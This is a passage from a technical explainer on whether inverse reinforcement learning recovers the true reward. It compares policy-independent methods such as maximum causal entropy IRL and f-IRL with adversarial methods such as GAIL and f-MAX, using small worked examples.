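# Can inverse reinforcement learning recover the true reward when the reward is fitted to a changing policy?

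## Learning a reward from demonstrations, and what counts as recovering it

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from a record of its behaviour. The reward function represents what the agent is trying to achieve by assigning a number to each action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave two uses for a solution to the inverse problem: a machine could learn a skill from examples, and a scientist could find out what reward a natural system is optimising.

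Many methods learn a reward and a behaviour together. A learner practises in the environment while a second component keeps adjusting the reward to favour the demonstrator's behaviour over the learner's current behaviour. The learner changes in response, and the reward has to change again. The reward that remains when this process stops may not be the demonstrator's own. Deciding whether it is requires a definition of recovering a reward, and there is more than one reasonable definition.

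### Why infer a reward at all

Copying a demonstrator's behaviour in the same environment is simpler than learning a reward, because it only requires fitting a model from situations to actions. The argument for learning a reward is that environments change. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) say that copying works badly for finding good behaviour in a new environment and for inferring what the demonstrator intended.

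Economists have long had the same interest under another name. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars very heavily for a long time and with little variation, so past behaviour alone is a poor guide to what drivers would do under a lower tax. A model of what drivers want can be solved again with the lower tax to predict what they would do. The largest published real-world application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved a measure of global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

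### The setting

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which has states s, actions a, a distribution over starting states, and dynamics T(s′ | s, a), the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. It also has a reward r and a discount factor γ, here a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

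A policy π(a | s) is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The demonstrator, or expert, has one, and so does the learner. The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward:

E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The occupancy measure d(s, a) of a policy records how often, with discounting, the policy visits each state-action pair. Multiplying each pair's reward by its occupancy and summing over all pairs gives the same expected return. The occupancy measure depends on the dynamics as well as the policy, so any reward built from occupancies also depends partly on the environment.

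Real demonstrators do not choose the best action every time. The usual remedy is to suppose that the expert maximises reward plus the entropy, or randomness, of its action choices. The resulting policy is the soft-optimal policy. In the notation of Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, three equations define it:

Q(s, a) = E[ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

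V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

Q is the soft value of taking an action and then behaving soft-optimally. V is the soft value of being in a state, a smoothed version of the largest Q available there. Each action's probability is proportional to exp Q, so better actions are more likely, but even bad ones have some probability. Taking logs of the last line gives log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). The log of the expert's policy is therefore the soft advantage, which measures how much better or worse each action is than the state's soft value.

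These equations give entropy a weight of 1. Rawat and Rust show that as the weight falls to zero, the policy approaches always choosing the best action, and as it grows, the policy approaches choosing uniformly at random. They also show that economists derive the same formula by assuming that people always pick their best option but the observer can't see everything that makes it best. Either way, each reward now has exactly one soft-optimal policy, but many rewards can share the same policy.

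### One behaviour, many rewards

If the expert is assumed to be optimal, with no entropy term, a reward of zero everywhere explains any demonstration, because every policy is optimal for it, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. Under the soft-optimal assumption, a zero reward no longer explains every demonstration, because it implies that the expert acts uniformly at random. The assumption also determines the scale of the reward. Doubling a reward does not change which action is best, but Gleave and Toyer note that it makes the soft-optimal policy less random, which an observer can see.

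Two kinds of change remain invisible. One is an added constant: raising the reward by c everywhere raises every value by c/(1 − γ) and leaves the comparison between actions alone. The other is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced as a way to speed up learning without spoiling the result. Pick any function Φ of the state, the potential, and replace the reward by

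r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any trajectory, the extra terms cancel. The agent receives γΦ(s₁) on the first step and loses the same amount, after discounting, on the second, and later terms cancel the same way. If the potential is bounded and the trajectory is infinite, only −Φ(s₀) remains. It depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions, so the ranking of policies is unchanged. Adding a constant to the reward is the special case where Φ is the same in every state. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from positive rescaling, any other transformation may make the agent suboptimal unless one assumes more about the environment. Gleave and Toyer extend the invariance to soft-optimal policies, where shaping lowers Q and V by the same Φ(s), so the difference between them does not change.

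A small example shows how different two equivalent rewards can look. Take two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "switch", which do what their names suggest. Let γ = 0.5, and let the true reward be 1 in state B and 0 in state A, whatever the action. Solving the three equations gives V(B) − V(A) = 1, and the expert picks the action leading to B about 62 per cent of the time from either state. Now shape this reward with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 2:

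| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay in A | 0 | 0 |
| A, switch to B | 0 | 1 |
| B, stay in B | 1 | 0 |
| B, switch to A | 1 | −1 |

The true reward is positive for being in B. The shaped reward is zero for staying in B, positive for entering it and negative for leaving it. Yet both rewards produce the same soft-optimal policy, which chooses B with 62 per cent probability from either state, so no number of demonstrations from this environment could distinguish them.

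The log of the expert's own policy, log π(a | s), is an even less informative reward that fits just as well. Rawat and Rust call it the trivial estimator. It reproduces the observed behaviour perfectly, and it is the true reward shaped by the potential V. Under this reward, the soft value is zero in every state whatever the dynamics, so the soft-optimal policy is always π. An agent trained on it therefore just copies the expert's action probabilities in every state.

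How large is the whole set of rewards that fit? *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives it in one line. With entropy weight 1, the rewards compatible with a soft-optimal policy are exactly

log π(a | s) + f(s) − γ E[ f(s′) | s, a ]

for an arbitrary function f of the state. Choosing f = V returns the true reward. In the two-state example there are four rewards to find, one for each state-action pair, and the policy supplies two independent numbers. The two missing ones are f(A) and f(B). *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved a version of it in 2002. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds one further freedom: the reward can take any value on state-action pairs that the expert has no chance of visiting.

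A shortage of data does not cause this ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) credits Russell with observing in 1998 that the reward stays undetermined even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

### Four standards of recovery

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and colleagues (2022) develop this point into a general framework in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* by asking which changes to a reward each application can tolerate. Four standards of recovery, each stricter than the one before, are enough for the question here.

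**Imitation** means that the learner ends up behaving like the expert, with the same occupancy measure. This criterion applies only to the learner, so the reward that trained it may be useless afterwards. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) say in *f-IRL* that this is normally the case in adversarial imitation learning, which trains a classifier against the learner. Researchers cannot train a new policy on the final reward, so they discard it.

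**Stationarity.** Ni and colleagues call a reward stationary if a new policy, trained on it from scratch until convergence, matches the expert. The obvious test is to freeze the reward, discard the learner and train a new one. The log-policy reward passes this test fully. The test is a good one, but Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2021) set out two limits in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. If the new policy does badly, the score does not show whether the reward or the policy's training is at fault. If it does well, the result applies only to the test environment.

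A reward **transfers** if it still produces the right behaviour after the dynamics change. Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled with respect to a set of dynamics if it yields the same optimal policy as the true reward under every member of that set. The set has to be stated, because if it contains only the training environment, transfer requires nothing beyond stationarity.

**Equality** means that the recovered reward is the true reward plus a constant. This is about the most one can learn from behaviour, and it is necessary for interpreting the reward as a description of the expert's aims.

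The two-state example shows how these standards differ. Suppose we change the environment so that "stay" moves the agent and "switch" keeps it where it is. The table gives the probability, before and after this change, that a new agent trained to convergence on each candidate reward chooses the action that leads to B.

| Reward | Original | Rewired |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, with or without a constant | 62% | 62% |
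| Shaped reward, stored by state and next state | 62% | 62% |
| Shaped reward, stored by state and action | 62% | 18% |
| Log of the expert's policy | 62% | 38% |
| Zero everywhere | 50% | 50% |

The rewards in the second and third rows have the same values in the original environment but differ when the dynamics change. A shaped reward that depends on the next state still gives the prize for arriving in B, whichever action takes the agent there. A reward stored against actions has the old destinations built in. It still rewards "switch" in state A, although "switch" no longer takes the agent out of A, so the agent stays there. Fu and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why shaped rewards can fail in new environments. Here the agent does worse than one that copies the expert outright, which gets the 38 per cent in the fourth row.

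The second row also shows that a reward can transfer without being equal to the true reward. The reward in that row gives correct behaviour under any dynamics, but a person who read it would wrongly conclude that the expert enjoys arriving in B and is indifferent to being there.

Adding a constant to the reward is harmless only if the agent cannot change how long the rewards continue. Gleave and Toyer warn that implementations often treat the reward after an episode ends as zero. A positive constant then rewards the agent for keeping the episode going. They report that in Hopper, a simulated robot task that ends when the robot falls over, a fixed positive reward on every step until the end is enough to produce behaviour that looks competent.

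### Two separate ways to fail

A method can miss the true reward because the demonstrations do not determine it. Under suitable conditions, restricting the form of the reward or using demonstrations from environments with different dynamics can remove the ambiguity described above, but a better algorithm cannot.

A method can also fail to recover the true reward because of its objective. If the objective defines the best reward relative to the learner's current policy, that reward changes whenever the policy does, and it may be useless by the time the learner matches the expert. More demonstrations do not fix this. Fixing it requires a different objective, or a different way of extracting the reward from the existing one.

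One failure can occur without the other. In the two-state world, suppose we know in advance that the reward depends on the state alone. The data then determine the reward up to an added constant, because the expert's 62 per cent implies that B is worth exactly 1 more than A. Suppose the same data are used by a method that trains a plain classifier to tell expert from learner and takes its output as the reward. Fu and colleagues observe that at the optimum such a classifier outputs one half for every state and action, because the learner's behaviour then matches the expert's. The learner heads for B 62 per cent of the time, like the expert, but a new agent trained from scratch on the final reward, which is now the same everywhere, does so 50 per cent of the time.

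## Objectives that score a reward by the policy it would produce

The classifier in the last example gave a useless reward because its output measured only the difference between the expert and the learner's current policy. The alternative is to score each candidate reward by the policy an agent would reach if it optimised that reward fully. The learner's current policy then does not affect which reward is best.

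### Two orders of optimisation

In an appendix to their paper on f-IRL, Ni and colleagues sort imitation methods into two classes by what they optimise first. Write L(r, π) for a loss that depends on a reward r and a policy π. Methods in one class solve

minimise L(r, π) over r, where π must be optimal for r

Choosing r also fixes π, so the loss is really a function of the reward alone. Methods in the other class solve

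maximise over π the minimum over r of L(r, π)

Here the inner step finds the best reward for the policy at hand, and a different policy generally has a different best reward.

Ni and colleagues call the first class "reward-dependent", because its policy depends on the reward, and the second "policy-dependent". "Policy-independent" is a clearer name for the first class, since its loss does not depend on the learner's current policy. If someone replaced the learner with a random policy halfway through training, the candidate rewards' scores would change under a policy-dependent objective but stay the same under a policy-independent one.

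If a reward has several optimal policies, the first form needs a rule for selecting among them. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes inverse reinforcement learning in this form and notes that such a rule may be necessary. The entropy term removes the problem because it gives each reward exactly one soft-optimal policy.

The word "adversarial" can apply to both classes. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, count the classic maximum entropy method as adversarial because it can be written as a game between a reward and a policy. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, make a more useful distinction based on which side of the game plays a full best response to the other. In maximum entropy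 methods, the policy is the best response to the current reward, and the reward changes in small steps. Generative adversarial imitation learning, the best-known policy-dependent method, instead uses the reward that is the best response to the current policy.

### The likelihood of the expert's actions

Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart introduced, is the standard policy-independent method. It assumes that the expert is soft-optimal and looks for the reward that makes the expert's recorded actions most probable. Let r_θ be a reward with adjustable parameters θ, π_θ its soft-optimal policy and V_θ its soft value. The objective is the discounted log-likelihood:

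ℓ(θ) = E_expert[ Σₜ γᵗ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Since log π_θ is Q minus V, each term of the sum equals, on average, r_θ(sₜ, aₜ) + γV_θ(sₜ₊₁) − V_θ(sₜ). The values cancel between neighbouring steps, just as shaping terms do, and leave

ℓ(θ) = E_expert[ Σₜ γᵗ r_θ(sₜ, aₜ) ] − E[ V_θ(s₀) ]

Gleave and Toyer point out that this cancellation requires demonstrations whose transitions exactly follow the environment's dynamics. With a finite set of demonstrations, the cancellation is approximate.

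The first term is the return the expert collects under the candidate reward. The second is the most any policy could collect under the same reward, including the entropy bonus. The expert's entropy does not depend on θ, so maximising ℓ means finding a reward that minimises the gap between the expert's score and the best achievable score. Making every reward larger does not help, because both terms rise together.

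Differentiating gives

∇ℓ(θ) = E_expert[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇r_θ(sₜ, aₜ) ] − E_π_θ[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇r_θ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The simplest case is a linear reward, r_θ(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a), where φ is a list of features that describe a step, such as the distance driven on a motorway. The gradient is then the expert's discounted feature counts minus those of the soft-optimal policy for the current reward. If the expert uses motorways more than that policy does, the weight on motorways goes up.

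Ziebart originally derived the same formula by looking for the policy with the greatest causal entropy among all policies whose feature counts match the expert's. Causal entropy is the entropy of each action given only what the agent knows at the time. The standard way to solve this constrained optimisation problem is to attach a penalty weight to each constraint. Gleave and Toyer show that these penalty weights play exactly the part of θ in the soft value equations, so one can read them as the weights of a reward. If the true reward is linear in the same features, matching the expert's feature counts also guarantees the expert's return under the true reward, even if the fitted weights are wrong.

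### Why a policy appears in the gradient

The objective depends only on the reward, but its gradient requires samples from a policy because V_θ(s₀) summarises every possible course of behaviour and we usually cannot compute it directly.

V_θ(s₀) is the largest sum of return and entropy that any policy can reach from the starting state. A small change in the reward affects it directly, because the previously best policy now earns a different return, and indirectly, because a slightly different policy becomes best. The indirect effect is zero to first order, since small changes to the policy at a maximum don't change the value to first order. The slope of V_θ(s₀) is therefore the expected feature count of π_θ, which can be measured by running π_θ in the environment.

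We can work through the calculation in the two-state world from the previous section, where the true reward for B is 1 and the expert goes there 62 per cent of the time. Suppose we know the reward is some number w in B and 0 in A, and every episode starts in A. The soft-optimal policy for w then goes to B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−w/2)). With the discount factor of 0.5, the expected discounted number of visits to B happens to equal this probability, so the gradient is 0.62 − 1/(1 + exp(−w/2)).

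| Candidate w | Soft-optimal chance of going to B | Gradient | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | +0.12 | −1.386 |
| 1 | 62% | 0 | −1.326 |
| 2 | 73% | −0.11 | −1.382 |
| 3 | 82% | −0.20 | −1.535 |

The likelihood has a single peak, at the true value. The learner's history does not enter the table anywhere.

If the comparison policy is held fixed at the random one, which is soft-optimal for w = 0, the difference between the expert's return and this policy's return is 0.12w. This difference has the same slope at w = 0 as the likelihood, so a first small step would be identical. But it increases linearly with no peak, so the best w is the largest one allowed. Recomputing the policy after each change of reward puts the peak at w = 1.

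Holding the wrong quantity fixed can also remove the training signal for the reward. *BiCQL-ML* (2025), which learns a reward only from recorded data, first trains a Q-function and then holds it fixed while adjusting the reward. The likelihood depends on the reward only through Q, so with Q fixed, its gradient with respect to the reward is zero, and the method has to fit the reward to the soft advantage instead.

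### Linear rewards give a well-behaved problem

The search for a policy with matching features is not convex in the policy's action probabilities, as Gleave and Toyer note, so in principle it could have misleading local solutions. Its dual, the search for reward weights, does not have this difficulty. For any one policy, return plus entropy is a straight-line function of θ. V_θ(s₀) is the maximum of these functions over all policies, so it is convex. The log-likelihood is a straight line minus a convex function, so it is concave, and any local maximum is a global one. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) concludes that ordinary gradient steps are enough for the earlier maximum entropy method.

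Writing the policy problem in terms of occupancy measures instead of action probabilities makes it convex as well. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) uses this change of variables for very large populations of interacting agents and obtains a convex dual problem for linear rewards.

In a small environment, a linear reward can represent any reward table, because every state-action pair can have its own feature. When a neural network represents the reward instead, the gradient formula still holds, but the likelihood may have several local maxima. Gleave and Toyer add that the feature-matching justification does not apply to a non-linear reward, although the method still seems to work well in practice.

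### A shortcut that assumes a deterministic environment

When the dynamics and the starting state involve no chance, the soft-optimal policy has a simple description in terms of whole trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its return:

p(τ) = exp( return of τ ) / Z, with Z = exp V(s₀)

This is the form of the original maximum entropy method, before Ziebart's causal version. Extending it to environments with chance by multiplying in the transition probabilities can make it predict the wrong behavior, as Gleave and Toyer show with an example. An agent can take a safe two-step route to a goal worth 1, or try a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise lands in a state worth −100. The safe route always has the higher expected return. But in the trajectory formula, a successful shortcut has a high return and its weight is only halved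 for its improbability, as if the agent had some control over chance. With strong enough discounting, the formula implies that the agent prefers the shortcut, so fitting a reward with it can misinterpret a sensible expert's behavior.

Ni and colleagues build f-IRL on this trajectory formula, so their central theorem is exact for a real soft-optimal agent only if the dynamics and the starting state are both deterministic.

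### f-IRL: matching the states that the expert visits

Unlike the likelihood, which compares actions, f-IRL compares only states. It searches for a reward whose soft-optimal policy spends the same share of its time in each state as the expert does, so it needs no record of the expert's actions. A user can also specify the desired state distribution directly, without an expert, for example as a bell curve around the point that the tip of a robot arm should reach.

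Let ρ_E(s) be the expert's share of time in state s, and ρ_θ(s) that of the soft-optimal policy for r_θ, where the reward depends only on the state. The objective is an f-divergence, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are:

L(θ) = Σ_s ρ_θ(s) f( ρ_E(s) / ρ_θ(s) )

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Setting f(u) = u log u gives the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when the learner rarely visits states that the expert visits, while f(u) = −log u gives the reverse, which is large when the learner visits states that the expert avoids. The loss is policy-independent because θ determines ρ_θ.

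To follow this loss downhill, one has to know how the distribution of states responds to the reward. Let n(s) be the number of visits to state s in one trajectory of T steps, and let α be the weight on entropy. Ni and colleagues' derivation starts from a result that one can write as

change in ρ_θ(s) per unit of reward added at state s* = cov( n(s), n(s*) ) / (αT)

Raising the reward at one state makes a second state more common if the same trajectories tend to pass through both, and less common if trajectories that visit one tend to miss the other. Combining this with the chain rule gives the theorem:

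∇L(θ) = (1/αT) cov( Σₜ h( ρ_E(sₜ)/ρ_θ(sₜ) ), Σₜ ∇r_θ(sₜ) )

The covariance is over trajectories of the soft-optimal policy, and h(u) = f(u) − u f′(u). For the forward divergence, h(u) = −u. In every case, h falls as the density ratio rises, so a gradient descent step raises the reward of trajectories that pass through states the expert visits more than the learner does.

The algorithm repeats four steps:

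1. Train a policy on the current reward with entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, and collect trajectories from it.
2. Estimate the density ratio ρ_E/ρ_θ at the states in those trajectories.
3. Put the ratios into the covariance formula to get a gradient.
4. Move the reward parameters a small distance against the gradient.

If the user specifies the target distribution, the second step requires only a model of the learner's state density. If only expert samples are available, f-IRL trains a discriminator D to tell expert states from learner states. The best possible discriminator outputs D(s) = ρ_E(s) / (ρ_E(s) + ρ_θ(s)), so D(s)/(1 − D(s)) equals the density ratio ρ_E(s)/ρ_θ(s).

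This is the same kind of classifier that failed in the previous section, but f-IRL never gives the classifier's output to the agent as a reward. It uses the output only to update the separate function r_θ. Once the learner matches the expert, the classifier outputs one half everywhere and every density ratio is 1. Every trajectory then has the same sum of h values, so the covariance is zero and r_θ stops changing, keeping the shape it has learned.

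In the published experiments, Ni and colleagues depart from the theorem when they have expert trajectories. They compute the covariance over an equal mixture of learner and expert trajectories, because early in training the learner may hardly ever reach the states that the expert visits, and its own trajectories then contain little information about how to improve. The resulting gradient is biased until the two distributions match. Until then, the steps are not true descent steps on the stated loss, so the theorem does not guarantee that they lead to a match.

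The other departure is that they update the reward before the policy has converged. On the simulated robot benchmarks, they run ten episodes of soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, starting from the previous policy, and then take one gradient step on the reward. The policy used in the gradient is therefore only roughly soft-optimal for the current reward, and the objective is independent of the policy only to the extent that this approximation holds.

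Chen and colleagues state that the basic form of f-IRL, with the forward divergence and a state-only reward, has a gradient proportional to that of the likelihood. Ni and colleagues treat f-IRL and maximum likelihood as different objectives, because maximum entropy methods compare distributions over whole trajectories and f-IRL compares distributions over states. The covariance formula supports Ni and colleagues' view, because it multiplies density ratios at one time step by reward gradients at another, and the likelihood gradient has no such products. The two gradients are proportional in special cases, including any world with only two states, but not in general. Both are zero when the learner's state distribution equals the expert's, so the difference matters mainly when no available reward can make the two distributions match exactly.

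### The price: reinforcement learning at every step

A policy-independent objective requires a new soft-optimal policy every time the reward changes. In *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, Wu and Choudhury (2024) call this a strange inversion because reinforcement learning, the harder problem, is solved inside the loop of imitation, which should be easier.

Swamy and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, getting within half of the best possible return takes standard methods a number of interactions that grows like the number of actions raised to the power of the episode length. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the difficulty with a binary tree. The expert always turns left and collects a reward at the leftmost leaf. Under a candidate reward, the prize may be at any leaf, so the agent has to search the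 tree to find it. With 20 turns there are about a million leaves, and the agent may have to search again when the reward changes.

Swamy and colleagues' bound covers any method that solves a full reinforcement learning problem in each round, including versions in which the reward is chosen as the best response. To address this, they start the learner from states in the demonstrations, while Wu and Choudhury add expert data to the learner's training. Other methods reduce the reinforcement learning done in each round by improving the policy only a little between reward updates.

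The amount of computation required also helps explain why policy-dependent methods became popular. According to *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024), the field moved to a game between reward and policy because log Z, the normalising term in the likelihood, is difficult to compute in large state spaces.

### What the exact optimum leaves open

Suppose that compute and data are unlimited and some candidate reward reproduces the expert exactly. A policy-independent method that reaches its optimum then produces a stationary reward, because the matching policy is by definition soft-optimal for the final reward. Ni and colleagues describe this class of methods as recovering the reward, but the two-level structure supports only the claim that the reward is stationary, not that it transfers or equals the true reward.

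The likelihood depends on the reward only through the soft-optimal policy, so it is flat along any change to the reward that preserves that policy, including potential shaping. Because the likelihood is concave, any local maximum is also a global maximum, but several rewards can share that maximum. In the two-state world, if the reward has a separate value for each of the four state-action pairs and gradient ascent starts with all four at zero, it ends at the best-fitting reward with the smallest sum of squares, because the gradient has no component along the flat directions. That reward is −0.3 for staying in A, 0.1 for switching from A to B, −0.1 for switching from B to A and 0.3 for staying in B.

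The reward found by the search has the maximum likelihood, and a new agent trained on it goes to B 62 per cent of the time, as the expert does. But this reward differs from the true reward on all four steps. In the earlier rewired environment, where "stay" and "switch" swap effects, an agent trained on it goes to B only 43 per cent of the time. A different starting point for the search would have produced a different reward with the same likelihood.

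Making the reward depend on the state alone can remove most of this freedom. Ni and colleagues state that f-IRL then recovers the true reward up to a constant, given a condition on how the environment's states connect. Their proof, which they take from Fu and colleagues, assumes that the learned reward yields the expert's policy. Matching state distributions ensures this in a deterministic environment if the expert is soft-optimal for some state-only reward, but not for every expert. For example, an expert that strictly alternates between states A and B spends half its time in each, and so does an agent that moves between them at random. f-IRL could therefore reach zero loss with a constant reward and a learner that moves at random.

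## Why a reward fitted to the current policy keeps changing

A policy-independent method has to find a new soft-optimal policy, or something close to one, for every candidate reward. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced a method, GAIL, that avoids this computation. Ho and Ermon asked why someone who only wants to imitate an expert should learn a reward at all, since learning one takes a lot of computation and still doesn't produce a policy. GAIL improves the policy a little in each round, using a reward that a classifier supplies for that round.

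### One round of GAIL

The classifier, or discriminator, outputs D(s, a), an estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert and not from the learner. Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way round, which changes the signs below but not the method. The policy and the discriminator play a game:

minimise over π the maximum over D of E_expert[ log D ] + E_learner[ log(1 − D) ] − λH(π)

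H(π) is the causal entropy of the policy, and λ sets how much it counts. A round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and collect trajectories.
2. Adjust the discriminator by a gradient step, so that it separates these trajectories from the expert's a little better.
3. Give every step of the learner's trajectories the reward −log(1 − D), and improve the policy on that reward with trust region policy optimization, an algorithm that limits how far the new policy can move from the old one.

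Suppose step 2 ran to convergence instead. The discriminator would then output D = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π), as in f-IRL, but with ρ_E and ρ_π now measuring how often the expert and the learner visit a state-action pair. The reward becomes

−log(1 − D) = log(1 + u), where u = ρ_E/ρ_π

The reward for a pair therefore depends only on the density ratio u, which has the learner's behaviour in its denominator. A pair can have a high reward because the expert visits it often or because the learner hardly visits it. When the policy changes, u changes, even though the expert's data stay the same. Ni and colleagues call such a reward non-stationary.

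GAIL works well as an imitation method. On most of the simulated robots Ho and Ermon tested, the learner almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance, and on a humanoid it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried. They described the discriminator as a "local cost function" that guides the policy, and did not claim it was a recovered reward.

### The same construction for other divergences

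With an optimal discriminator, the inner maximum of the game equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, up to a constant. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are. GAIL minimises this divergence minus λH(π). Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) extended the construction to other f-divergences in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* and called the result f-MAX. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) proposed a similar formulation at about the same time.

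In f-MAX, the optimal discriminator outputs f′(u), and the agent's reward is

u f′(u) − f(u)

This is the function h from the f-IRL theorem with its sign reversed, although f-IRL takes the density ratio over states and f-MAX takes it over state-action pairs. f-IRL uses the function's value only to adjust its separate reward function, while f-MAX gives that value to the agent as the reward. For the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, f-MAX's reward is log u − 1, and the constant −1 does not affect the examples below.

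### An expert who does not change and a reward that does

In a world with one state and two actions, left and right, an expert goes left 80 per cent of the time and right 20 per cent. Neither action affects what happens later, so with an entropy weight of 1, a soft-optimal agent's log-odds of going left equal the reward for left minus the reward for right. The expert's true reward must therefore be higher for left than for right by log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39.

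The table gives the rewards that an exact discriminator would produce against three different learners. In each cell, the reward for left comes first.

| Reward | Learner at 50/50 | Learner at 90/10 | Learner at 80/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL, log(1 + u) | 0.96, 0.34 | 0.64, 1.10 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| Reverse divergence, log u | 0.47, −0.92 | −0.12, 0.69 | 0, 0 |

Both rewards are higher for left than for right when fitted against the 50/50 learner. Against the 90/10 learner, both are higher for right, although the expert still goes left four times as often as right. When the learner matches the expert, each reward is equal for left and right. The expert is the same in all three columns, so the reversal comes entirely from the change in the learner.

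This is the right correction signal, because a learner that goes left too often should go left less. But if someone stopped training with the learner at 90/10 and read the reward as a description of the expert, they would conclude that the expert prefers right.

### The reward is valid only near the policy that produced it

Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, name two drawbacks of a reward that depends on the current policy. Such a reward reliably reduces the divergence only if each policy update is small enough, and a policy that maximises it will not, in general, match the expert.

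In the two-action world, large updates make the learner oscillate. Training the 90/10 learner to convergence on the log-ratio reward, with an entropy weight of 1, leaves it going left only 31 per cent of the time, because the reward favours right by 0.81. Recomputing the reward against this new learner and training to convergence again returns it to 90/10, so it alternates between the two policies for ever. Without an entropy term, the swings are larger, and the learner goes right every time under the first reward and left every time under the next.

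The same problem is more misleading when the learner starts at 50/50, because the first reward is correct. It is 1.39 higher for left than for right, which is the true difference, and training on it to convergence gives the expert's policy. But the next reward is zero for both actions, and training on that to convergence returns the learner to 50/50. The first reward was correct only because the 50/50 learner's log-probabilities are equal and cancel out of the comparison. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning adds the learner's log-probability back in so that it cancels out at every policy.

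In worlds with more than one state, even a random learner need not give a usable reward. Return to the two-state world with states A and B, where the expert moves to B 62 per cent of the time and episodes start in A. Against a learner that acts at random, the log-ratio reward is

- −0.37 for staying in A and 0.13 for switching to B;
- 0.44 for staying in B and −0.06 for switching to A.

A new agent trained to convergence on this reward goes to B 66 per cent of the time, more often than the expert. The expert reaches B more often than the random learner, which raises the density ratios of both actions in B. Those higher values give an agent that plans ahead a further reason to go to B, on top of the difference between the actions themselves.

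Ho and Ermon limit the size of each policy step in GAIL so that noise in the policy gradient does not change the policy too much. This limit also helps with the first drawback, because GAIL recomputes the reward before the policy has moved far from the one it was fitted to. It cannot address the second, because it controls how the learner uses the sequence of rewards but does not make any of them valid elsewhere.

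Arenz and Neumann note that practitioners usually update the discriminator only slightly in each round, because the policy's gradient can vanish if the discriminator becomes too good. They add that density ratios are hard to estimate for pairs that neither the expert nor the current policy visits. A saved discriminator therefore reflects a mix of the most recent policies, and its values are unreliable exactly where a new agent would begin to explore.

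### A reward can have the right value and the wrong direction

Small steps help only if the reward gives the right direction for improving the current policy. GAIL's reward does, because the discriminator already maximizes the game's value for that policy. If the policy changes slightly, readjusting the discriminator has no first-order effect on the game's value, so the learner can treat the reward as fixed for one small step.

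A reward outside this scheme can lack that property. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that f-MAX could not handle the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, so they proposed a separate method, FAIRL, whose reward is −u log u. The average of this reward over the learner's visits equals minus the forward divergence, so a policy with a higher average is closer to the expert. But the policy affects both the visits and u, and a policy update that holds the reward fixed accounts only for the change in visits.

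When the learner is 50/50, the FAIRL reward is −0.75 for left and 0.37 for right, so a small step on this reward makes the learner go right more often and moves it further from the expert. When the learner is 90/10, the reward is 0.10 for left and −1.39 for right, so a small step makes it go left more often, which is again away from the expert. With exact density ratios, the learner in this example never reaches the expert's 80/20 split unless it starts there.

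In the published experiments, FAIRL performed about as well as the adversarial method with the log-ratio reward on four simulated robots, and sometimes better. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest that the learner first covers the region around the expert's behaviour and then moves inwards. The two-action world has no such surrounding region, so it can't be used to predict how FAIRL behaves on a robot. But good imitation is weak evidence about a reward, because FAIRL's learners imitated well even though it gave lower rewards to the actions that the expert chose more often than the learner did.

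### A perfect match leaves the reward undetermined

Small steps and exact density ratios still leave a problem at the end of training. Leave out the entropy term and the details of the classifier, and write the game's payoff as

G(π, r) = expert's return under r − learner's return under r

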